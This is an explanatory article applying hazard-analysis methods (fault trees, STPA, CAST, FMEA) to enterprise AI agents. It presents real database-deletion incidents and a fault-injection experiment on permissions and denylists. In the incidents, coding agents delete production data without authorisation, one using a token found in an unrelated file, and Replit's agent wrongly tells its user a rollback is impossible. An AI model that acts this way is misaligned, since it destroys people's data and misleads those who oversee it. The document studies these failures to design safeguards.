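# Hazard analysis for AI agents in enterprises

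## Hazard analysis and AI agents

Hazard analysis is the part of systems engineering that identifies how a system could cause harm and how to prevent it, ideally before any accident happens. Engineers have developed its methods since the late 1940s for missiles, chemical plants, aircraft and spacecraft. Companies now let AI agents send emails, change databases and pay out money, and researchers have begun to apply the same methods to these agents.

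Much of what can go wrong with such an agent is what banks call operational risk. *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (2023), part of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international capital rules for banks, defines this as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. An agent that deletes a customer database can involve all four causes at once: a faulty system, an employee who granted too much access, a missing approval process and an outside supplier. The capital rules govern how much money a bank must hold against such losses, while operational risk engineering uses engineering methods to trace how the losses come about and change the design to make them rarer or smaller.

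### How an agent works

An agent is a language model in a software loop. The software sends the model a task and a description of the tools it may call. A tool is a function or outside service, such as a database, an email account or a cloud API (an interface that lets one program send commands to another). The model produces text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The software then makes the call, adds the result to the earlier text, and sends it all back to the model. The loop repeats until the task is done or the software reaches a limit on time or cost. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a company add an outside supplier's tool with little new code.

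Most agents also have some form of memory, such as notes that the software stores and feeds back in later sessions. They also hold credentials, the passwords or access keys under which their tool calls run. These credentials limit how much damage an agent can do. A database will execute a delete command sent with an administrator's key, whether a person or an agent wrote it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the tradeoff companies make when they use agents, which are more flexible than older automation but often less predictable.

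For a risk analyst, the main difference between an agent and a chatbot is that an agent's actions take effect immediately. A person usually reads a chatbot's output before acting on it and may catch a mistake, but an agent's mistake, such as a wrong payment, may take effect before anyone sees it.

An agent that passes a test may still act differently next time. A language model typically draws each word from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different tool calls on different runs. Engineers also cannot predict the behaviour from the model's design. Khlaaf (2023) writes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

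The system can also change while the analyst is studying it. A company usually rents the model from one supplier and some of the tools from others, and any supplier may release a new version without telling the company. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that test results apply only to the exact configuration tested. If the prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, the affected parts need new tests.

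Hazard analysis developed around hardware, which makes it awkward to apply to AI agents. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who work on complex engineered systems and found that formal hazard analysis was used mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Teams elsewhere tended to find it too slow, and one interviewee said that once a team finishes reviewing the existing work, it must start again. Eight interviews arranged through personal connections and referrals are weak evidence about an industry, but the interviewee's point applies even more to agents that suppliers can change overnight.

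### Loss, hazard, failure mode and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between four words that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A retailer's refund agent can illustrate the differences. It processes customers' emails, looks up their orders in a database and calls a payment tool to send money back.

A loss is an outcome that the organisation or others affected find unacceptable, such as the retailer paying out money it does not owe or a customer waiting weeks for money they are owed. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough. The retailer has a hazard if the payment tool accepts any amount the agent enters, whether or not it matches the order. This hazard can exist for months without causing a loss, until a fraudulent email or a garbled order record triggers one. A failure mode is a specific way in which a component or process step can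 fail, such as the model turning a price of 40.00 into a refund of 4,000. Risk is the combination of a loss's likelihood and severity.

The distinction between a hazard and a failure mode matters because the two require different fixes. A better prompt might prevent the misplaced decimal point, but that removes only one failure mode, and the hazard remains. A payment tool that rejects any refund larger than the order removes the hazard, because it also stops overpayments from failure modes nobody has thought of yet.

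Definitions of risk vary. ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the international guideline better known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes beneficial effects. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, prefer to define it by likelihood and severity, because ISO 31000 focuses more on an organisation's own objectives than on the safety of everyone affected. Their definition is more useful for hazard analysis, which deals only with harmful effects.

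In its simplest mathematical form, which Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, set out before explaining why it is hard to apply to language models, the total risk per year is a weighted sum:

R = Σ fᵢ cᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often adverse event i happens per year and cᵢ is what it costs each time. If one refund agent overpays by $200 five hundred times a year and another makes a single $100,000 overpayment each year, both have R = $100,000. A finance director would be unlikely to treat them alike, which is one reason engineers usually record likelihood and severity separately before combining them. The sum also requires a complete list of adverse events and the frequency of each, and neither exists for a new kind of system.

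### From identifying a risk to treating it

ISO 31000 divides risk management into steps. The first three make up risk assessment. As Reid and colleagues describe them, the team identifies risks by asking what could happen, analyses them by asking what it can measure about their likelihood and impact, and evaluates them by deciding whether each is acceptable or needs treatment. The fourth step, treatment, means choosing safeguards and putting them in place. The team monitors and reviews throughout, and returns to the first step when something changes.

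For the refund agent, the retailer would identify the overpayment as a risk. It might analyze this risk by running a thousand old emails through a test copy of the agent and counting the wrong amounts. It would then evaluate the risk by comparing the result with what it will tolerate, and might treat it with the cap on refunds. These steps do not determine how much the retailer ought to tolerate. ISO 31000 is general guidance, and ISO does not offer it as a standard for certifying companies. A third edition is in preparation.

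Evaluation needs a scale, and a common choice is the one in the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers cite as MIL-STD-882E. Khlaaf recommends this standard as a starting point for AI. It divides accidents, which it calls mishaps, into four severity classes. Meeting any one of a class's criteria is enough to place a mishap in that class. The table omits the criterion for environmental damage.

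| Severity class | Monetary loss | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | $10 million or more | Death or permanent total disability |
| Critical | $1 million to under $10 million | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital |
| Marginal | $100,000 to under $1 million | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day |
| Negligible | Under $100,000 | Injury or illness that costs no working day |

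The standard's monetary limits suit weapons programmes. It classes a $90,000 loss as "negligible", but a loss of that size might close a small retailer, so a company would have to set its own limits. The standard allows this with formal approval.

A second scale rates likelihood from "frequent" through "probable", "occasional" and "remote" to "improbable", with "eliminated" for hazards that no longer exist. A matrix then turns each pair of ratings into a risk level. The two refund agents with the same R now get different risk levels. Overpayments of $200 that happen all the time are negligible and frequent, so the risk is medium. An overpayment of $100,000 that will happen several times in the agent's life is marginal and probable, so the risk is serious.

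The Department of Defense does not rely on this matrix for software, however, because, in its view, engineers cannot derive the failure probability of a software function from historical data as they can for hardware. It replaces probability with the software's degree of control. In the highest category, "autonomous", the software acts with no possibility of a safe intervention in time. In the second, independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. In the third, another party must complete each command, and in the fourth, the software only informs a person's decision. Developers must do more analysis as the software's control and the severity of the hazard increase.

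The scheme covers software that controls hardware, but it applies fairly well to payments. Suppose the refund agent could cause a critical loss. If it pays at once and nothing can stop the payment, it belongs in the most demanding tier, where developers must analyse requirements, architecture, design and code and also do in-depth safety testing. If it only advises a clerk, safety testing is enough. Nobody can inspect a language model's billions of learned parameters the way the standard expects developers to inspect code. When the required analysis is incomplete in the top tier, the standard requires the programme to record a high risk. The company can then either formally accept that risk or give the agent less control.

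### Six methods

The methods for finding hazards differ in where the analyst starts and what the analyst ends up with.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) originated in US military procedures of the late 1940s. Analysts examine how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. They list these failure modes in a table and rank them to decide what to fix first.

Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s while working on the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with one unwanted event and works out which combinations of earlier events could have caused it, joining them with AND gates (all must happen) and OR gates (any one is enough). As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes, the finished tree shows the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the accident, and can be used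 to estimate its probability.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a structured form of team brainstorming that the chemical company ICI developed in the 1960s. The team goes through a process section by section, identifying possible deviations by applying guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to what should happen there. It then lists each deviation with its possible causes, consequences and remedies.

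The early history of the bow-tie diagram is less clear, but the oil company Shell did much to spread it in the 1990s. The diagram places one hazardous event in the middle, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. On each line, analysts mark the barriers, which are the safeguards that prevent the event or limit its consequences. The diagram also helps them look for common-cause failures, in which several components or barriers fail from one shared cause, such as a flaw in a model that two approval checks both run on.

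Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Thomas (2020) describes its four steps: define the losses and hazards, draw the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios that could lead to them. A control structure is a diagram of who or what directs each process, with commands going down and feedback coming up. A control action is unsafe if giving it, withholding it, mistiming it, or stopping it too soon or too late creates a hazard. Analysts use the unsafe control actions to derive safety constraints, which are rules the system must follow to stay out of a hazardous state.

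The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel introduced the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) in 2004. Analysts start from everyday work, describing the functions that people and machines carry out, and ask how ordinary variation in those functions could combine to create a hazard. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) stresses that this can happen even though no control has failed. The analysis produces a map of the functions and of the places where variation in one affects others.

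### Failed parts and unsafe interactions

Older hazard analysis methods mostly look for component failures. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, argue that this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do in the whole system, and have no feedback loops, and if analysts can examine their interactions pair by pair. Electromechanical systems came close enough to meeting these conditions, but software-heavy systems often do not, and they can cause accidents even when every part meets its specification.

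One example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Sensors in its legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software would shut off the descent engines. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded in flight. This was normal behaviour, but the software requirements did not mention it. To spread the load on the processor, the software engineers had the program start early, so it was already running when the false signal came, and it cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface. A more everyday example involves the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the device, and the cars had to be towed ashore.

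Agents are prone to accidents of this type because an agent is a feedback loop in which each tool result shapes the next call. Suppose the refund agent sends a valid refund request and the payment service pays it, but the confirmation arrives a second after the software has stopped waiting. The software reports a timeout, so the model follows its instructions and calls the tool again, and the service pays a second valid request. The customer is refunded twice, although no single part has malfunctioned. Pan and colleagues give a similar case, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it.

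How far this counts against the older methods is in dispute. Khlaaf considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI-based systems. These methods were developed for hardware, which fails at random and at rates engineers can measure, whereas a software fault comes from the design and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Pan and colleagues keep FMEA but extend its table to cover wrong tool choices, stale memory, breaches of authority and failures among several agents, as well as faulty components. The two positions are closer than they appear, because Khlaaf accepts FMEA for component defects within a broader analysis, and the extended FMEA is broader because it has rows for interactions. However, extending the table cannot provide a procedure for finding those interactions, so an analyst still has to think of an interaction such as the late confirmation before adding a row for it.

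STPA does offer such a procedure. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that the traditional methods found, and many more, at lower cost. But this is their own method, and the evidence they cite is talks at MIT's own workshops, so the claim needs outside support. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies STPA to AI, says more cautiously that no technique, including STPA, can guarantee a complete list of hazards. The two families of methods also overlap. Leveson and Thomas class HAZOP as a traditional method, but its guide words identify deviations, which can occur even when every part works.

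### The order of preference for safeguards

After a team finds a hazard, it has to choose a safeguard. MIL-STD-882E ranks the options by effectiveness in five steps. For an agent, grouping design changes with engineered safety features reduces these to four.

The best option is to remove the hazard. The retailer gives the agent no payment credential, so the agent drafts a refund and a clerk sends it. The agent can no longer pay anyone by mistake, although the clerk may still approve a bad draft.

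If that would defeat the purpose of having an agent, the next choice is to design the system to limit the danger as far as possible. The payment service rejects refunds above the order value and any second refund on the same order, so a late confirmation can't lead to a duplicate refund. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent also gets only the permissions its task requires, so its key works for refunds but not for supplier payments.

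Detection and warning come third. For example, a system might alert the finance team when refunds exceed an hourly total. Such alerts offer limited protection against agents' errors because agents act faster than people respond. An agent that issues a $200 refund every two seconds will have paid out $60,000 if it takes ten minutes for somebody to open the alert. A warning is more useful if the payment service also holds each refund for an hour.

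Instructions come last, which in the military standard means signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. For an agent, the equivalent is a line in the prompt telling it never to refund more than the customer paid. Such a line is easy to add and probably helps, but it works only when the model follows it. The Department of Defense says that training and warnings cannot move a hazard to "eliminated", and that programmes should avoid relying on such measures alone where the loss could be critical or catastrophic. Pan and colleagues reach the same view for agents. They would write an agent's instructions as carefully as those for a junior operator, restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted account, and turn the written rules into permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive.

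Some risk, which engineers call residual risk, nearly always remains after all this. Under MIL-STD-882E, an authorised official must accept it before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. If later experience shows that the risk is higher than the official believed, someone must accept it again.

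## The PocketOS database deletion traced to its causes

PocketOS is a small company that makes software many car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent used a single command to delete the live production database those firms depend on. The cloud provider that hosted the database recovered the data about two days later. PocketOS's founder and the provider both published accounts, so outsiders can trace the causes in some detail. Fault tree analysis and CAST, an accident-investigation method related to STPA, both suit this task.

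### The accident and the recovery

The founder, Jer Crane, described the accident the next day in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that he was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and, without being asked to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which the cloud provider, Railway, keeps a database's files.

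To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a key that gives a program access to Railway's API. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and says he did not know it could do more. The agent sent Railway one request with the command "volumeDelete" and the volume's identifier, and Railway's API carried it out at once. The volume held the production data, and its backups appeared to be deleted too. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

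The agent may have meant to delete only the staging data. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment. If staging and production were two instances of one volume, deleting the volume would have destroyed both. Neither Crane nor Railway describes the mix-up in that much detail.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The latest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. When he wrote his post, 30 hours after the deletion, the firms were working again, with large gaps in their data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* misreports those 30 hours as the length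 of the outage.

Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. But Crane says he had alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes of the deletion and received a reply. If both accounts are right, most of the two days was spent getting the problem to somebody who could solve it.

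Railway then changed its API to delay volume deletions by 48 hours. According to Abdelwahab's company blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway's web interface, already had 48 hours to undo it, whereas the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups.

### What each account supports

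Crane and Railway agree on the command, the immediate deletion and the token's broad access. Crane is the only source for the credential mismatch, the nine seconds, the rules he had given the agent and the harm to his customers. Railway is the only source for the claims that the backups only looked unavailable and that it keeps separate "disaster backups" off-site for every customer. Both had interests to protect, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway sells hosting to the people reading about the accident. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement when Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) covered the recovery.

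Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane says every token is "effectively root", meaning it gives unlimited control. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already create tokens for a single workspace or project, and that Crane's token had the broadest access available. Railway's documentation supports Abdelwahab on this. In August 2025, its *Public API Reference* listed three types of token and told customers not to share the account-wide one. But Crane has a point about restricting what a token can do. Apart from a login scheme for third-party apps, the token types Abdelwahab lists differ in how much of an account they reach, and none is limited to managing domains.

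Much of the press coverage quoted the agent's "confession". When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent answered that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. This answer is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model keeps no record of why it produced an earlier command. When asked for a reason, it generates a new explanation from the text in its context, which by then included the rules, the deletion and Crane's question. The agent might well have produced a similar apology whatever had led to the command.

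The confession also overstates the violation. The rule it quotes bans destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. A request to Railway's API is not a git command, so the agent arguably broke the spirit of the rule but not its wording. The confession's factual statements are more useful because an investigator could check them. A log of the agent's tool calls would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume first, but Crane's post does not include one.

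### A fault tree for lost data

The tree starts from an unwanted event, called the top event. Here the top event is "production data cannot be recovered", meaning that nobody can restore a recent copy. PocketOS got its data back, so the top event did not occur, and the tree can show what prevented it as well as what nearly caused it.

An AND gate needs every event directly below it, and an OR gate needs only one. The letters mark basic events, which the analyst does not break down further.

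```
Production data cannot be recovered (AND)
├── The live data is gone (OR)
│   ├── A deletion takes effect (AND)
│   │   ├── Railway receives a valid delete command (OR)
│   │   │   ├── The agent sends one (AND)
│   │   │   │   ├── A: the agent tries to delete the volume
│   │   │   │   ├── R: the agent can read a Railway token
│   │   │   │   └── S: the token works on production
│   │   │   └── H: a person deletes the wrong volume
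│   │   └── I: Railway deletes immediately, with no undo
│   └── W: somebody wipes the volume
├── V: the volume's backups disappear with it
├── X: PocketOS has no recent copy elsewhere
└── P: Railway does not restore a disaster backup
```

Two of the branches come from other Railway customers. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* deleting the wrong production volume with the same API command. In May, after Railway's change, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked in *Production Data Loss* for help with a replaced volume. The reply on Railway's forum was that a deleted volume has a 48-hour grace period, but that there is "no path forward" after a wipe, which empties a volume without deleting it.

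The tree can be written as a formula, with a multiplication sign for AND and a plus sign for OR:

T = ((A × R × S + H) × I + W) × V × X × P

Multiplying out the brackets gives three terms:

T = A×R×S×I×V×X×P + H×I×V×X×P + W×V×X×P

Each term is a minimal cut set, so preventing any one of its events breaks that path. The table shows how single changes would affect each path.

| Change | Agent deletes the volume | Person deletes the wrong volume | Somebody wipes the volume |
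|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the token where the agent cannot read it | Broken | Open | Open |
| Use a token that works only on staging | Broken | Open | Open |
| Delay API deletions by 48 hours | Broken | Broken | Open |
| Store the volume's backups separately | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Keep a daily copy with another provider | Broken | Broken | Broken |

The delay works only if somebody notices the deletion within 48 hours. Crane noticed within minutes, but a company might take longer to notice the loss of a database it uses once a month.

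Railway's recovery means that either V or P was false on 24 April. The volume's backups may have survived and only looked unavailable, or Railway may have used a disaster backup. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper makes clear which copy Railway used. Customers could not have counted on either copy. A Railway employee had told antjanlaban that the deletion was permanent and offered no recovery, although Abdelwahab says Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not customers set up their own.

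Analysts can also use fault trees to estimate probabilities. If events are independent, the probability that all of them occur is the product of their probabilities. Suppose a company could lose its live volume, lose the backup and find its off-site copy unusable, and that each of these has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given year (the figures are invented). If the events are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000,000. But if losing the volume always destroys the backup, the probability of losing the backup once the volume is lost is 1, and the chance of all three rises to 1 in 10,000. The backup adds no protection against this kind of loss, because a common cause destroys both copies.

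Some Railway customers knew about this common cause before the accident. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny worried that accidentally wiping the production volume would also delete the backups. Another forum user suggested an off-site copy. Railway's documentation page *Backups* lists as a known limitation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway now tells customers that backups protect "against data mistakes, not against deleting the volume itself", and recommends logical dumps, which are exports of a database's contents that customers can store elsewhere.

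### The same accident in CAST

Nancy Leveson developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) from the same theory as STPA, but it begins with a loss that has already happened. The investigator gathers the facts, draws the control structure and asks why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time. The investigator then looks for weaknesses across the whole structure, such as poor communication or unmanaged change, and recommends improvements.

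In CAST, a controller is any person, organisation or program that directs something else. Each controller has a process model, its picture of the thing it directs. A wrong process model can make a harmful command look sensible. The safety constraint that failed at PocketOS might be written as "Nobody can permanently destroy production data unless a responsible person has confirmed it."

```
Crane (PocketOS)
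   ↓ task, written rules         ↑ replies and results
Agent (Claude Opus 4.6)
   ↓ proposed commands           ↑ output of commands
Cursor (coding tool)
   ↓ API requests with a token   ↑ API responses
Railway (cloud provider)
   ↓ keep, delete or restore     ↑ state of the volume
Production volume and backups
```

The model and Cursor together make up the agent, but the diagram separates them because a different company can change each one. Crane also dealt with Railway directly when he created tokens and relied on its backups.

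Crane had reasons to think that his data was safe. He had chosen Anthropic's flagship model, written rules against destructive commands and given the agent a task in staging. He thought the token could only manage domains, and the page where he created it gave no warning that it could do more. He also believed that he had backups. He could have learned from Railway's documentation that he was wrong on both points, but he would have had to go looking for it. Computing reports that many people on X blamed Crane as well as his suppliers. He could have removed the token from the file and kept a copy of his data elsewhere. In CAST, the analyst then asks what would have shown him the danger in time. A practice restore onto an empty account would have exposed the problem with the backups.

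The agent's process model is harder to establish. Its explanation and the structure of Railway's API both suggest that it treated the volume as belonging only to staging. The request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, with nothing to show that production used it. Railway also accepted the token, so the agent got no refusal that might have prompted it to stop.

Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as saying that its guardrails can stop commands likely to destroy a production environment. The reason they did not stop this one is unknown. The command used curl, a common program for sending web requests, so a filter that checks only program names could have missed it, because such a filter cannot distinguish a request that reads a page from one that deletes a disk. Crane may also have allowed Cursor to run commands without his approval, but his post does not mention this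 setting.

Railway's engineers designed the API for scripts. A developer writes a deployment script, checks it and then runs it many times, so a deletion in the script is probably deliberate. People clicking through a dashboard make slips, so Railway gave them time to undo a deletion. Agents also send commands through the API, but a person may not have checked them first. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the assumptions behind the API hold less well for agents and less experienced users.

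Railway had also received a warning. When antjanlaban lost a volume on 13 April, the employee who replied knew that the API bypassed the dashboard's safeguard and pointed to the documentation. The answer was accurate, but a CAST investigator would ask whether support staff had a way to report the hazard to the engineers who could remove it. Railway announced its fix only after Crane's post, which drew more than 6.8 million views, although Cooper says possible improvements to the platform were already in development.

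Railway was encouraging customers to connect agents. Crane says the company promoted its MCP server, which gives agents a set of Railway tools, the day before the accident. Abdelwahab presents the server as the safer route because it offers only predefined tools and uses short-lived tokens for projects that the customer selects. The server would not have protected PocketOS while the old token remained in a file, because the agent could still have used that token to call the API directly.

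Railway's fix also changed the feedback users get when they delete a volume. In August, the user alfer-svg reported in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* that the delete command returned "true" but the volume stayed on the list. The 48-hour delay may explain this, but the user thought it was a fault and tried several other ways to delete the volume. An agent might do the same and end up wiping the volume, an operation that has no delay. Railway's API documentation still described deletion as permanent that month.

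### What the two analyses find

Both methods identify the token, the immediate deletion and the loss of the backups along with the volume. The fault tree is better at comparing remedies. It shows that a daily copy with another provider would break all three paths, and PocketOS could have arranged one without waiting for changes from Cursor or Railway. It also shows that Railway's fix still allows wiping. But the tree contains only events that the analyst thought of. Someone working from Crane's post alone would probably have drawn just the agent's path and might have concluded that removing the token solved the problem.

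CAST explains why the events in the tree happened. The token was in the file because Crane misunderstood what it could do, and the API deleted data immediately because Railway had built it for a different kind of user. These explanations suggest remedies that are not in the tree, such as a clear warning when a customer creates an account-wide token, a route from support staff to engineers, and an emergency contact for lost data. However, CAST does not rank these remedies. It also relies heavily on what people say afterwards to explain why their actions seemed reasonable, and what the agent says afterwards is of little use.

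PocketOS would benefit most from the tree, which leads quickly to a cheap safeguard the company can put in place itself. CAST has more to teach Railway, which serves many customers and can correct the conditions that misled them. Neither analysis measures how much a safeguard reduces the damage, which the experiment in the next section examines.

### User error or AI error

Amazon had a similar accident in December 2025, and the public argument was mostly about whom to blame. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report that cites four unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had let its Kiro coding agent fix a problem without intervention. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records that Kiro reportedly deleted and recreated part of the working environment.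 AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, was then unavailable for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China.

Amazon rejected this version and blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action, and that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

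These explanations are compatible, because the outage required both the agent's choice, which the Financial Times's sources emphasised, and the permissions, which Amazon emphasised. A small fault tree for the outage would join three events with an AND gate: the agent tries to delete the environment, its permissions allow the deletion, and nobody else has to approve it. Amazon's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which addresses the missing approval. That review can catch a mistake by an engineer or an agent, so Amazon did not need to resolve the disagreement first.

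Blaming "user error" also ends the investigation too early. An investigator using CAST would ask why the engineer had broader permissions than expected and why nobody had noticed. Amazon's internal report may answer these questions, but the company has not made it public. Amazon was well placed to act on the answers because it employed the engineer, built the agent and ran the cloud service. PocketOS, by contrast, depended on three other companies for its model, coding tool and hosting.

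*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes another accident that raises the same difficulty. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to update a website. A setup mistake on his new laptop led the automation to treat the live system as safe to delete, and it erased the network, the services and a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support. He made the setup mistake and the agent carried out the deletion, but he concluded that by letting the agent make and execute the changes from start to finish, he had removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion.

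Blame still matters to a court deciding who should pay, but it can distort the records a company uses for prevention. In the AI Incident Database's entry on Kiro, an automated classifier listed the main cause as "AI", even though the entry includes Amazon's denial. A record that listed the agent's action, the permissions and the missing approval separately would be more useful to an engineer.

An agent's involvement in an incident is worth recording even when the agent was not to blame. Excessive permissions are a hazard whoever holds them, but the risk depends on how often the holder misuses them, and agents may do so more or less often than people. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. In March 2026, however, Nolan reported that internal Amazon documents about a series of outages had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that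 the reference had disappeared before the meeting to discuss the outages. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that none involved AI-written code. If a company drops such details from its records, it cannot later count how often agents were involved.

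## An experiment on which safeguards limit database damage

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-industry community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and that Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody was to change the live system. The agent told him a rollback was impossible, but according to Vanlightly, he tried one anyway and recovered his data.

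Alexey Grigorev's accident in February 2026 began with a setup that lacked a state file, the list of cloud infrastructure that the program Terraform manages. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he explains that this created duplicates. While cleaning them up, his agent loaded an old state file that listed the live course platform of DataTalks.Club. The agent's "terraform destroy" command deleted the platform and its automated snapshots, and AWS needed 24 hours to restore a snapshot that Grigorev could not see.

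In both cases, as at PocketOS, instructions did not stop the agent, and the data was recovered from a copy the agent could not reach. Nobody can rerun these accidents with another model, stricter permissions or a different database to find out which would have helped. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares these changes in an experiment.

### Causing mistakes on purpose

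The experiment uses a form of fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause faults in a system to see how it copes. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes the classical version, which introduces faults into hardware, operating systems or APIs. To test safeguards against an agent's mistakes, the engineer injects the mistake directly. For example, a script deletes every order in a test database, first with no safeguard and then with each safeguard in turn, and the engineer compares the data before and after. This is quicker than waiting for an agent to make the mistake, and it avoids crediting a safeguard with preventing damage when the agent never made the mistake.

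Kaya and colleagues built an imaginary shop with production and staging data and marked one production row in fifty as protected. They counted a loss as permanent if a protected row was missing or altered without good reason and they could not restore it using the database's own ways of undoing changes. On 8 October 2026, before collecting data, they registered their hypotheses and the thresholds for supporting them, so that they could not choose either to fit the results.

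The first part of the study used no model. Scripts applied 22 mistakes to four relational databases, which store data in tables: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Each mistake ran under five permission setups:

- the default account, which usually has unlimited power
- the least-privilege account that the vendor's documentation describes
- a simple denylist, which is a filter that blocks commands matching forbidden patterns
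- a stronger denylist
- the least-privilege account together with the stronger denylist

The scripts ran everything with and without each vendor's recommended minimum backup. SQLite has no user accounts, so two of the setups do not apply to it, which leaves 792 combinations.

In the second part, live agents worked on nine database engines across 9,468 trials. The tasks contained hazards that the prompts did not mention. In one task, the agent was told that the disk was 95% full and asked to free some space, but the tables it might remove contained protected rows. The agents used either the default account or the least-privilege account, and had no denylist or prepared backup.

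### Results of the scripted mistakes

With the default account and no backup, 53 of the 63 mistakes that applied to PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB permanently destroyed protected rows, as did 15 of the 17 that applied to SQLite. The four databases differed on only one mistake, dropping (deleting) a table inside a transaction, which is a group of commands that a user can cancel together. Cancelling the transaction restored the table on PostgreSQL and SQLite, but not on MySQL and MariaDB, which make the deletion permanent immediately.

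The table shows how many of the 53 harmful cases each barrier stopped.

| Mistake | Harmful cases | Stopped by least privilege | Stopped by strong denylist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Deleting many rows | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Overwriting many rows | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Changing a table's structure | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Dropping a table with a found administrator password | 3 | 0 | 3 |
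| Running a staging clean-up on production | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Using a command form that evades the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dropping a table in a transaction, then cancelling | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 53 | 29 | 38 |

The totals overstate the denylist's effectiveness, because the same people wrote the denylist and the list of mistakes in the same week. Least privilege also had an advantage in one row of the table, since it was defined as an account that cannot change a table's structure. The table is more useful for understanding what each barrier can detect. Permissions apply to types of command, so an account that may delete one row can usually delete all of them. A denylist checks a command's wording, so it can catch an update that applies to every row but misses any harmful command for which it has no pattern. Neither barrier can detect when the agent has confused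 production with staging.

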